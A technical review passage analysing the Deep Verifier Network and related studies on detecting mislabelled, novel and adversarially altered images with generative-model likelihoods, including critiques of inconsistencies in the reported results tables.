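If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a reconstruction that is off by 0.1 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values scores about 15 nats lower than a perfect one. The verifier can therefore detect a wrong label only if the label changes the decoder's output.

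The evidence lower bound does not guarantee that the decoder will use the label. The encoder receives the whole image, so it can put everything the decoder needs into z, including the category. Given a photograph of a cat and the label "truck", the decoder would then reproduce the cat accurately from z without using the label. As a result, the score would estimate p(x) rather than p(x|y).

The remedy is to remove the label information from the code. If z describes only things like position, colour and background, the decoder has to get the category from y. For the mislabelled cat, it should then draw a truck with roughly the cat's position and colours, which would match the photograph poorly. Che and colleagues encourage this separation, which they call disentanglement, by penalising the mutual information between z and y. This measures how much one variable reveals about the other and is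 zero when they are independent.

Computing it exactly is impractical, so they train another network, T(y, z), to tell real pairs of label and code from randomly matched ones. It learns to increase the quantity

Î(y, z) = E_real[−s(−T(y, z))] − E_random[s(T(y, z))]

where s(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). If T can separate the two kinds of pair perfectly, Î approaches 0. If labels and codes are independent, T can do no better than output 0 for every pair, which gives −2 log 2, or about −1.39. The encoder learns to push Î down while T pushes it up. The full loss, which training minimises, is

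L = −E[log p(x|z, y)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + λ Î(y, z)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One of the two versions of this loss in the paper has the opposite sign on the penalty, which would reward dependence between code and label. The accompanying text and the other version make clear that this is a slip.

### Computing the score

During training, the decoder receives codes from q(z), the mixture that the encoder produces over all the training images. This mixture can differ a lot from the standard Gaussian p(z), so Che and colleagues use q(z) in its place when they score an input. They have no formula for q(z) and estimate it with a further network, a discriminator D(z) that learns to tell samples of p(z) from samples of q(z). The best possible discriminator outputs p(z)/(p(z) + q(z)), which rearranges to

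q(z) = p(z) · (1 − D(z)) / D(z)

If D(z) is 0.2 for some code, for example, that code is four times as probable under q(z) as under the Gaussian.

To score an input x with predicted label ŷ, the verifier draws 100 codes z₁, …, z₁₀₀ from the encoder and computes

L₁₀₀(x|ŷ) = log [ (1/100) Σᵢ q(zᵢ) p(x|zᵢ, ŷ) / q(zᵢ|x) ]

A code contributes a lot to the score if it is common in training and the decoder reproduces the image well from it. Dividing by q(zᵢ|x) corrects for drawing the codes from the encoder instead of from q(z). On average, the score is a lower bound on the model's log p(x|ŷ), and it approaches that value as the number of codes grows. Che and colleagues list a single forward pass at test time as an advantage of the method, but 100 codes require 100 decoder evaluations per image, though these can run in parallel.

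### What the theorem guarantees

Che and colleagues support the design with a theorem. It first confirms that the evidence lower bound is valid on average over the training distribution. The bound is tight if the encoder is flexible enough and z and y are independent given x. The theorem then gives conditions under which the score is based on the correct density. Codes and labels must be exactly independent, and the decoder must be perfect, meaning that p(x|z, y) equals q(x|z, y), the true distribution of training images with that code and label. In that case

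E[p(x|z, y)] = p_d(x|y)

where the expectation is over codes from q(z) and p_d is the distribution of the training data. Independence makes q(z) the same as q(z|y), so averaging q(x|z, y) over the codes gives the distribution of images with label y. Without independence, the average would include codes that rarely or never occur with that label, for which the decoder has had little or no training.

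The result holds for any encoder. Che and colleagues point out that this includes one that maps every image to zero, because the decoder must then model p(x|y) on its own. This case also shows how much the theorem relies on a perfect decoder. With only one code, a decoder trained on squared error could output only one image per label, a blurred average of all the planes or all the cats, and Gaussian noise around that average is a very poor model of the actual photographs.

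The theorem covers only the training distribution. Real decoders are imperfect, and training limits their average error over the training pairs. Those pairs include no logos or house numbers, so the theorem does not bound the error of the verifier's score for them.

### The argument that novel inputs score low

Che and colleagues offer an informal argument about novel inputs, with two cases. The encoder was not trained on anything like the input, so its behaviour is undefined, but it must still output some code.

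1. The code is rare in training. Then q(z) is low, which lowers the score.
2. The code is common in training. Since codes and labels are nearly independent, the code and the predicted label together look like an ordinary input to the decoder. The decoder should therefore produce a familiar-looking image of class ŷ. The novel input is not a familiar image, so the reconstruction must be bad, and this lowers the score.

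By this argument, disentanglement might matter for detecting novel inputs as well as wrong labels. If codes still carried label information, a common code could be paired with a predicted label it rarely occurs with, and the decoder's output for that pair would be unpredictable.

The reasoning in both cases has gaps. In the first, q(z) comes from the discriminator D(z), which was trained only on samples of p(z) and q(z). Its output for a code unlike those samples is as unpredictable as any other network's output on unfamiliar data. The second assumes that a familiar-looking image must be far from a novel one in squared pixel error, but a blurred sky with a faint shape in it may be close to many smooth images unrelated to planes.

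Ordinary variational autoencoders do fail this way. *Robust Outlier Detection by De-Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (2022) reports that a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. A model trained on photographs of faces gave high likelihoods to traffic signs. However, neither example tests disentanglement, and Che and colleagues argue that their penalty protects the verifier from this problem.

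### Results on unfamiliar images

The benchmark comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018). It uses a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers labelled by digit. Each trained classifier is tested on three sets of unfamiliar images. Two are Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes. The third is SVHN for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 for those trained on SVHN. This makes 18 combinations of classifier, training data and unfamiliar data.

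Che and colleagues compare their verifier with ODIN and with the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues, which measures how far an input's features inside the classifier lie from the nearest class average. Lee and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods in two ways, one using data that included images from the same unfamiliar dataset as the test, and the other using only familiar images and adversarial versions of them. Che and colleagues report results for both. The table gives AUROC in percent for the ResNet classifiers trained on CIFAR.

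| Familiar / unfamiliar | ODIN, first setup | Mahalanobis, first setup | Verifier, first setup | ODIN, second setup | Mahalanobis, second setup | Verifier, second setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | 94.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 94.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 93.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 72.0 | 84.4 | 86.3 |
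| CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet | 87.6 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 83.6 | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 85.6 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 95.2 |

Across the 18 combinations in the first setup, the verifier's AUROC ranges from 97.3% to 99.9%. It beats ODIN by a wide margin in most of them but never beats the Mahalanobis method by more than 2 points. Its advantage over the Mahalanobis method is sometimes larger in the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% TPR. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, for example, the verifier rejects 95.2% of house-number images, while the Mahalanobis method rejects 82.5%.

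The second setup is the fairer comparison because it gives the rival methods no unfamiliar images, and the verifier supposedly needs none. The verifier's largest gain in true negative rate is with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where it rejects 86.2% of house-number images, compared with 41.9% for the Mahalanobis method.

Twelve of the 18 combinations use Tiny ImageNet or LSUN as the unfamiliar data. Lee and colleagues took their resized copies of these datasets from the ODIN code repository, and Che and colleagues also refer to the resized version of Tiny ImageNet. These appear to be the files that Zhang and colleagues later excluded from OpenOOD because their artefacts made detection trivial. The other six combinations pair CIFAR with house numbers, with either one as the unfamiliar data, so the benchmark has no pair of similar datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. High scores on it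 do not establish that the verifier can recognise a new kind of object in an ordinary photograph.

Che and colleagues plot the verifier against the simplest classifier-only score, the maximum softmax probability, for only one pair of datasets, with Tiny ImageNet as the familiar data and LSUN as the unfamiliar. The verifier performs much better. Lee and colleagues report results for the maximum softmax probability on all 18 combinations, with AUROC ranging from 70.8% to 95.4%.

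### What each part contributes

Che and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time and measuring how well the verifier separated CIFAR-10 images from photos of house numbers, using labels from the ResNet classifier.

| Version | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Without the mutual-information penalty | 62.6 | 84.7 |
| With p(z) in place of q(z) | 95.3 | 96.7 |
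| With an encoder that also receives the label | 93.7 | 95.5 |

The penalty matters most by far. Withholding the label from the encoder also helps. Che and colleagues explain that the label may be wrong at test time, which could confuse the encoder. By contrast, *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021), which aims to detect altered images, gives both the encoder and decoder the true label in training and the classifier's prediction afterwards. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), which builds a novelty detector for systems that learn by trial and error, also conditions both networks.

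It is hard to explain why the penalty helps so much with house numbers. If the decoder ignored the label completely without the penalty, the score would approximate log p(x). Other image models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher log p(x) to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so the AUROC would be below 50%. But the verifier without the penalty scores 84.7%, so either the decoder still uses the label to some extent or something else in the design separates the two datasets.

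The jump from 84.7% to 99.2% is also puzzling. With ten labels, a correct label adds at most 2.3 nats to a familiar image's score, so the label term could produce a large gain only by giving house numbers much lower scores. For most house numbers, the animal or vehicle label chosen by the classifier would have to be extremely improbable under the verifier's own model compared with the other nine labels. Otherwise the penalty must improve the input term, perhaps by limiting how much of an unfamiliar image the code can carry.

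A version of the verifier without labels would help decide between these explanations. Che and colleagues did not test one because they consider p(x|y) the core of the method. They also did not test the verifier on familiar images with deliberately wrong labels, which would directly measure how much the label affects the score.

### Adversarial examples

Che and colleagues also tested the verifier on images altered by three attacks. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps that increase the classifier's loss. DeepFool searches for the nearest altered image that the classifier labels differently. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) uses optimisation to balance the size of the alteration against its effect on the classifier. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, CW reduced a DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 0.1%.

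The competing detectors were trained on images altered by a simpler one-step attack, while the verifier was trained without any altered images. The table shows the range of AUROC values across the two types of classifier and the three training datasets. The Mahalanobis figures come from Lee and colleagues.

| Attack | Mahalanobis method | Deep Verifier Network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 72.2–93.5 | 95.5–98.1 |
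| CW | 86.2–97.0 | 96.4–99.8 |
| BIM | 95.4–99.5 | 99.6–100 |

At first sight, these impressive results support the idea that p(x|y) reveals the mismatch between an altered image and its new label. The mismatch would have to be large, because if scores for clean and altered images follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 97% means that their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

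The CIFAR-100 results make this explanation less convincing. Che and colleagues use the CIFAR-100 test set as the clean images in the comparison, and they report that the DenseNet mislabels 22.27% of them, so many clean images have wrong labels too. Yet the AUROC for BIM is 99.94%, which means that a clean image scores higher than an altered one in all but 0.06% of pairs. Even if misclassified clean images account for all of those exceptions, they still outscore altered images more than 99.7% of the time.

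A wrong label alone cannot explain this difference. Perhaps ordinary mistakes tend to pick a similar category, such as another kind of tree, while the attack leads to unrelated ones. The verifier may also be detecting the alteration itself. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.22 for BIM and 0.05 for CW, so BIM leaves a larger alteration to detect.

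The same error rate limits how many ordinary misclassifications the verifier can catch. The DenseNet mislabels 2,227 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the images rejects only 500. At least 1,727 mislabelled images (78%) therefore pass, even if the verifier ranks every mislabelled image below every correctly labelled one. Che and colleagues list misclassifications among the errors their framework can verify but report no test on them.

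The attacks were also aimed only at the classifier. An adaptive attack, which targets the verifier as well, is a much harder test.

### Image captions

A verifier can in principle check any output it can use as a condition, and Che and colleagues tried this with image captions. They trained one captioning model on Oxford-102, which has 8,189 photographs of flowers, and another on CUB-200, which has 11,788 photographs of birds. Each photograph has ten written descriptions. The verifier turns the caption into a list of 128 numbers and uses that list in place of the label. Its decoder has the architecture of a GAN generator designed to produce images from text.

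Its task was to reject images from other collections after the captioning model had described them. The results, in percent, were far weaker.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC | Verification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Birds | 55.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 |
| Flowers | LSUN scenes | 50.5 | 71.8 | 76.2 |
| Flowers | COCO photographs | 40.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| Birds | Flowers | 39.8 | 68.4 | 72.5 |
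| Birds | LSUN scenes | 36.3 | 65.4 | 69.5 |
| Birds | COCO photographs | 35.4 | 60.7 | 71.0 |

A person could distinguish nearly all the bird pictures from those of rooms and buildings, but the verifier's AUROC on that pair is only 65.4%. Che and colleagues call these results a powerful baseline for later work, but they give no figures for any other method, so it is unclear whether the task is hard or the verifier performs poorly.

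The method could work less well with captions than with labels because a dataset has thousands of different captions and few images share exactly the same one, so the decoder has much less data to learn what each condition implies. The captioned collections also contain detailed photographs, whereas the classification benchmark uses 32-by-32-pixel images, many with resizing artefacts. The gap between the two sets of results may partly reflect how easy the classification benchmark is.

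Accuracy is higher than AUROC in five of the six rows, which is unusual. This can happen if some unfamiliar images score higher than almost all the familiar ones, as researchers have come to expect from other density models.

### Contradictions in the tables

Che and colleagues state that they set the verifier's threshold using only familiar images, so the choice between the two tuning setups should not affect the verifier. AUROC also does not depend on the threshold. Yet the verifier's AUROC differs between the setups in 16 of the 18 combinations. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, it drops from 98.8% in the first setup to 86.3% in the second. The Mahalanobis method, which does have settings to tune, drops from 98.4% to 84.4% on the same combination.

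Retraining the verifier from a different random start could explain small differences, but hardly one of 12.5 points. Che and colleagues may instead have chosen other settings, such as λ, separately for each setup. A passage next to the threshold figure in the published file, apparently left over from a draft, describes tuning hyperparameters on one of five unfamiliar datasets. It is unclear whether the passage applies to the results in the main table. If it does, the first setup does not support the claim that the verifier works without unfamiliar examples.

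A second contradiction involves the table's "verification accuracy". Che and colleagues describe this measure as independent of the threshold, and their figures for ODIN and the Mahalanobis method match the "detection accuracy" reported by Lee and colleagues, which is the best accuracy at any threshold when familiar and unfamiliar images are equally common. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, the table gives the verifier an accuracy of 99.9% but a true negative rate of only 93.7% at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

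The 99.9% accuracy and the 93.7% true negative rate cannot both be right. An accuracy of 99.9% means that the error rates on familiar and unfamiliar images average 0.1%, so the verifier accepts at least 99.8% of familiar images and at most 0.2% of unfamiliar ones. A stricter threshold that accepts only 95% of familiar images would reject at least as many unfamiliar images, so the true negative rate would have to be at least 99.8%. With a true negative rate of 93.7%, the accuracy could be at most 97.5%.

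Other rows have the opposite problem. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the verifier accepts 95% of familiar images and rejects 98.5% of unfamiliar ones. Its best accuracy must therefore be at least 95%, whatever the mix of images, but the table lists 94.8%. In total, 5 of the 18 accuracies in the first setup are incompatible with the true negative rates beside them.

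AUROC has a similar limit. Che and colleagues also built versions of the verifier on Glow, a normalizing flow, and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. In the second setup, with the CIFAR-100 ResNet and Tiny ImageNet, the Glow version rejects 92.2% of unfamiliar images while accepting 95% of familiar ones. For a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar one scores above the threshold and the unfamiliar one below it 87.6% of the time (95% × 92.2%). The AUROC must therefore be at least 87.6%, but the table gives 86.6%. The PixelCNN results in the same row are inconsistent in the same way.

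Glow's results are also surprising because Che and colleagues report that in their experiments it tended to give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. A detector with that tendency should have an AUROC below 50%, yet the Glow version scores 98.2% and 98.5% at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers in the first setup. Adding the label would have to reverse the ranking almost completely. Since a correct label adds so little to a CIFAR-10 image's score, nearly all of the reversal would have to come from the label lowering the scores of house numbers. The paper's main text does not explain how the Glow version uses the label or why it avoids ranking unfamiliar images higher.

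Che and colleagues misreport some results for competing methods. They list ODIN's true negative rate for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with the ResNet as 96.6%, but it is 69.6% in Lee and colleagues' table, so they seem to have swapped the digits. They also swapped the Mahalanobis method's DeepFool and CW results for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

Che and colleagues make a more consequential error about classification accuracy. They claim that ODIN and the Mahalanobis method increase the classifier's error rate, citing rates of 4.81% on CIFAR-10 and 22.37% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.51% and 22.27% for the classifier they use with the verifier. But Lee and colleagues report those higher rates for an ordinary DenseNet on clean images. The comparison is therefore between two unmodified classifiers and provides no evidence that either method reduces accuracy.

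Many of these problems could be typing or copying errors, and none shows that the verifier doesn't work. But they make it impossible to tell which reported figures are correct, and small leads over the Mahalanobis method mean little when the same verifier's AUROC can differ by 12.5 points between two columns. Rerunning the experiments would show which figures are right, but the paper gives no link to code. There appears to be no independent replication and no later study comparing the Deep Verifier Network with newer detectors on the same data.

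## Diagnostic experiments: does likelihood notice a wrong label or a novel input?

A benchmark result such as the Deep Verifier Network's AUROC on house numbers may reflect a drop in density caused by the label, by the novelty of the images, or by an incidental property such as contrast. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by measuring likelihoods on inputs chosen for the purpose. Most of their models were not conditioned on labels, so those experiments test only the input term, log p(x). The main exception is Fetaya and colleagues, who trained models of p(x|y).

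### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10 without labels and measured the likelihood it assigned to test images. The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. This is how many bits per value an ideal compression program based on the model would need, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39.

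Over 3,072 pixel values, that difference comes to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, in favour of the house numbers. The whole distribution of scores is shifted, so a few extreme images do not explain the difference. The same thing happened with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits, and one trained on faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. However, a Glow trained on house numbers does not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

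Nalisnick and colleagues tested several possible causes. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained models left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. They also examined the two parts of a flow's log density separately: the density of the image's point in the simple distribution and the correction for stretching space. House numbers scored slightly lower on the first part, as they should, but so much higher on the correction that their total was higher. But house numbers still had the higher likelihood when the team rebuilt Glow so that the correction was the same for every image.

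Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them. Let p* be the distribution of the training images, q that of the house numbers, and x₀ their shared mean. Approximating log p(x) by a quadratic around x₀ gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariances of the two datasets and ∇² log p(x₀) is the curvature of the log density at the mean. For the rebuilt Glow, the log density curves downwards from the mean, so the dataset with less spread lies closer to the peak and gets the higher average. The variance of house-number pixels is between 11% and 21% lower than that of CIFAR-10 pixels, depending on the colour channel.

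The quadratic approximation is crude, and the derivation covers only flows with a constant correction, not the original Glow, the PixelCNN or the autoencoder. But if the explanation is right, lowering an image's contrast should raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey and found that it did. Under the original Glow, single-colour images needed only 0.59 bits per dimension, so a verifier that thresholded this density would accept them more readily than a photograph of a plane.

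### What a label could change

Suppose a class-conditional model implied the same p(x) as the unlabelled Glow. A correct label would add at most 2.3 nats to a CIFAR-10 image's score. For the average house number to score below the average CIFAR-10 image, the classifier's chosen label would therefore have to lower the house number's score by nearly 2,290 nats. The model would have to give that label a probability below 10⁻⁹⁹⁰.

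The label term cannot lower the score when the classifier picks the label that is also most probable under the generative model. The most probable of ten labels has a probability of at least one in ten, so its label term is zero or positive, and the house number keeps its entire advantage. This makes it even harder to explain the AUROC of about 98% that Che and colleagues report for their Glow-based verifier on the same two datasets.

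A model trained with labels could imply a different p(x), and Nalisnick and colleagues did not train one. Some indirect evidence suggests that the difference would be small. Fetaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving a density model the labels did not improve its likelihoods and sometimes made them slightly worse.

### Right labels and wrong labels

Fetaya and colleagues built their own version of Glow in which each class has its own Gaussian in the simple distribution. The model gives p(x|y) exactly for every label, so it can also classify. They trained it in three ways on CIFAR-10:

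| Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| With an added classification loss | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| With a few latent dimensions reserved for the class | 84.0% | 3.53 |

The images were padded with channels of random noise, so these likelihoods are not strictly comparable with those of Nalisnick and colleagues. In the table, the model with the best likelihood is by far the worst classifier.

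The contrast is larger for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. When trained only for likelihood, it reached 3.05 bits per dimension but classified just 25.5% of the images correctly. With a heavy weight on classification, its accuracy rose to 85.8%, but its likelihood worsened to 3.34 bits per dimension. That difference of 0.29 bits per dimension is about 890 bits per image, while identifying the correct label among ten takes only 3.3 bits. A developer who chose the model with the best likelihood would get one that barely distinguishes the classes.

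Fetaya and colleagues then used a model that classifies well to score each test image twice, once under its correct label and once under the most probable wrong label. The two sets of scores overlapped so much that a wrong label did not make an image look like an outlier.

The scores overlap because changing the label can affect the log-likelihood much less than changing the image. The lead of about 14 nats that makes the correct label 99.999% probable is 20 bits. A 32-by-32 colour image at 3.5 bits per dimension has a log-likelihood of about −10,750 bits, so this lead is less than 0.2% of the total. If two photographs differ by just 0.1 bits per dimension, their scores are 307 bits apart, 15 times the gap between a right and a wrong label.

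This test uses the hardest wrong label for each image. Ordinary classifier mistakes are probably similar, but an attack may produce a label under which the image has a far lower density.

The model's density contains information about the label: the label with the highest density is the right one 84% of the time. A verifier could therefore reject any prediction that differs from that label. But the classifiers it would check are much more accurate. A classifier with 95% accuracy, which is typical of the networks in the Deep Verifier Network tests, is wrong on only 5% of images, while the generative model is wrong on 16%. So on at least 11% of images, the classifier is right and the verifier rejects its answer. Correct rejections can make up at most 5% of images, so more than two thirds of the rejections would be false alarms.

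### Blends of two images

A blend of a cat and a truck belongs to neither class, so a useful density should be low for it under both labels. Fetaya and colleagues made such blends by taking two real images x₀ and x₁ from different classes and averaging them pixel by pixel:

x_α = α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₀

They moved α from 0 to 1 in small increments and recorded the likelihood at each step. They used only pairs in which the model classified both real images correctly and gave each a likelihood above the detection threshold.

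On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the model behaved as intended. The likelihood fell between the two digits, and the predicted probabilities of both classes dropped quickly. Of 1,487 pairs, only 0.5% stayed above the threshold along the entire path.

On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs. Fetaya and colleagues tested 1,179 pairs, and every blended image passed the threshold, even though it rejected 21.4% of real CIFAR-10 test images. The predicted label changed smoothly from one class to the other, so they described the model as mashing the classes together.

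Contrast is a possible explanation. An even blend of two unrelated images has about half their pixel variance, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that lower contrast raises the likelihood. MNIST could differ because most of its pixels are almost pure black or white. Blending two digits produces grey strokes, which hardly ever occur in the training data.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many ways, so the blends alone do not show which difference matters. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that it was the amount of variation unrelated to the class. Most pixels of an MNIST image are easy to predict once its label is known, but a CIFAR-10 image labeled "cat" can still vary in pose, position, lighting and background.

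To test this, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The same pixels still identify the digit, but the rest of the image is much harder to model. They blurred the backgrounds by different amounts to control the amount of irrelevant detail.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits, strongly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 1.67 |
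| Digits, lightly blurred backgrounds | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits, unblurred backgrounds | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With unblurred backgrounds, the model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but the likelihoods of its blends followed the CIFAR-10 pattern, so poor classification cannot be the cause of the failure. This is the most informative experiment in the paper because it changes the background while keeping the digits and labels the same. It is the image version of the Gaussian example in which 3,072 irrelevant numbers outweighed a clear difference between two classes.

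The experiment does not show why blends score so well. Blending two of these images also averages their backgrounds, which lowers the contrast over most of the picture. Nalisnick and colleagues, who point to the variance of the data, would predict the same result as Fetaya and colleagues, who blame training by maximum likelihood.

### Dividing by a background model

If irrelevant detail dominates the likelihood, one remedy is to estimate its contribution and subtract it. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed this idea for identifying bacteria from DNA fragments 250 letters long. Their familiar data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and their unfamiliar test data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016.

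An autoregressive model trained on the familiar classes separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 62.6%. Ren and colleagues found that its likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. This share varies between groups of bacteria but does not identify a class, so a new bacterium can get a high likelihood from its GC-content alone.

The method assumes that an input consists of two independent parts, a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, so that p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S).

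1. Train a model p_θ on the familiar data.
2. Replace a random share of the letters in each training sequence, typically 10% to 20%, and train a second model p_θ₀ on the results.
3. Score each new input with the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

The random replacements should destroy meaningful patterns but leave overall statistics such as GC-content mostly intact. If both models give the background part the same probability, that probability cancels, and the score depends only on the semantic part.

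On the bacteria, the ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, compared with 63.4% for a classifier's maximum softmax probability and 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. For images, Ren and colleagues replaced pixel values in the same way. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 9.5% against house numbers, so the house number had the higher likelihood in about nine out of ten random pairs of one image from each dataset. The ratio raised the AUROC to 93.1%. For clothing against handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4%. The likelihood in that case had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of black pixels.

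These large gains depend on the method's assumptions. The method treats objects and backgrounds as independent, which they rarely are in photographs, since ships, for example, are usually on water. It also depends on how much of the input is replaced. Replacing too little would leave meaningful patterns in the background model, and replacing too much would destroy the background statistics as well. Ren and colleagues chose the share using other unfamiliar data: bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, and letters in unusual fonts. They report that simulated unfamiliar data can also work.

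In theory, a classifier trained to separate familiar inputs from randomly altered ones estimates the same density ratio as the two generative models. Ren and colleagues trained such a classifier, and its AUROC on clothing against digits was 45.5%, compared with 97.3% for the ratio of the two models with no further adjustment. The two methods evidently extrapolate very differently to images that neither saw in training. The ratio's success therefore depends on how these particular density models behave far from their training data, which the derivation does not cover.

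Ren and colleagues trained their models without labels, but a verifier could apply the same correction to a class-conditional density by computing log p(x|ŷ) − log p_θ₀(x). The label term would stay the same size while the input term would vary less between familiar images, so wrong labels should become easier to detect. Unlike the ratio between two labels, this score would also keep some evidence of novelty. Ren and colleagues did not test it, and its benefit would depend on how much the input term still varies after the subtraction.

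### Do better models fix the problem?

The early experiments used models from 2018 and 2019. If their failures came from poor density estimates, models with better estimates should detect unfamiliar inputs more reliably. Li and colleagues tested this with several sizes of RealNVP, another normalizing flow. They trained the models without labels on photographs of celebrities' faces and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The models with the worst likelihoods detected CIFAR-10 poorly, and detection improved at first as likelihood did, but beyond a certain point further gains in likelihood made the AUROC worse.

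Li and colleagues also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model that works on compressed versions of 256-by-256-pixel images. It was trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They scored images with the diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The score was reasonably good at detecting novel images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. When they added noise to the texture photographs and ran the model, it often restored them accurately, even though it had never trained on them.

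Li and colleagues describe this model as unsupervised, but the original Diffusion Transformer takes a class label as input, and they do not state which label, if any, they supplied. Their result is evidence that a modern generative model can give unfamiliar images good scores. It does not show whether supplying a predicted label would have changed those scores.

### When novel images are easier to denoise

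The texture result probably arises because some images are easy to restore. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) turns this idea into an exact decomposition. A denoiser estimates the clean image from a noisy one, and its squared error serves as a novelty score. Detection works if the average error is higher for novel images than for familiar ones.

Let D_p be the best possible denoiser for familiar images and D_q the best possible one for novel images. For a novel image x with noisy version x_t, the error of the familiar denoiser splits into two parts:

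x − D_p(x_t) = [x − D_q(x_t)] + [D_q(x_t) − D_p(x_t)]

The first bracket averages to zero for any given noisy image, because D_q predicts the average clean image that could have produced it. The cross term in the squared error therefore vanishes. Subtracting the familiar denoiser's average error on familiar images gives

Δ(t) = B(t) + M(t)

Δ(t) is the average error on novel images minus that on familiar images at noise level t. M(t) is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy novel images, so it is never negative. B(t) compares how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser. If novel images are easier, B(t) is negative. If its magnitude also exceeds M(t), novel images get lower errors than familiar ones and the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

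Javid and colleagues estimated both terms with house numbers as the novel images and CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar ones. Their estimates also relied on a denoiser trained on house numbers, which a real detector would not have. House numbers were so much easier to denoise that M(t) offset only 18% to 51% of their advantage. The sum of the estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed difference. As with flows and autoregressive models, the score depended more on how simple the images were than on whether they resembled the training data.

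The decomposition also exposes a gap in an earlier argument. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that a denoiser trained on familiar inputs has a larger average error on novel inputs than on familiar ones. But it proves only that, on novel inputs, this denoiser does no better than one trained for those inputs, which means that M(t) is not negative. The proof does not address B(t), which can reverse the ranking. In the paper's experiments, plain denoising error had an average AUROC of only 65.2% across 12 pairs of datasets, which fits the later analysis.

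### How a label could help a denoiser

Javid and colleagues illustrate the reversal with familiar data that lie on two parallel sheets and novel data that lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts the midpoint, which is correct for all of the novel points but none of the familiar ones.

In that example, the denoiser receives no label. Suppose instead that each sheet is a class and the denoiser receives the label. If the sheets are two units apart and the noise is heavy, the squared errors in the direction between them are approximately as follows.

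| Point | No label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, correct label | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar, wrong label | 1 | 4 |
| Novel, halfway between the sheets | 0 | 1 |

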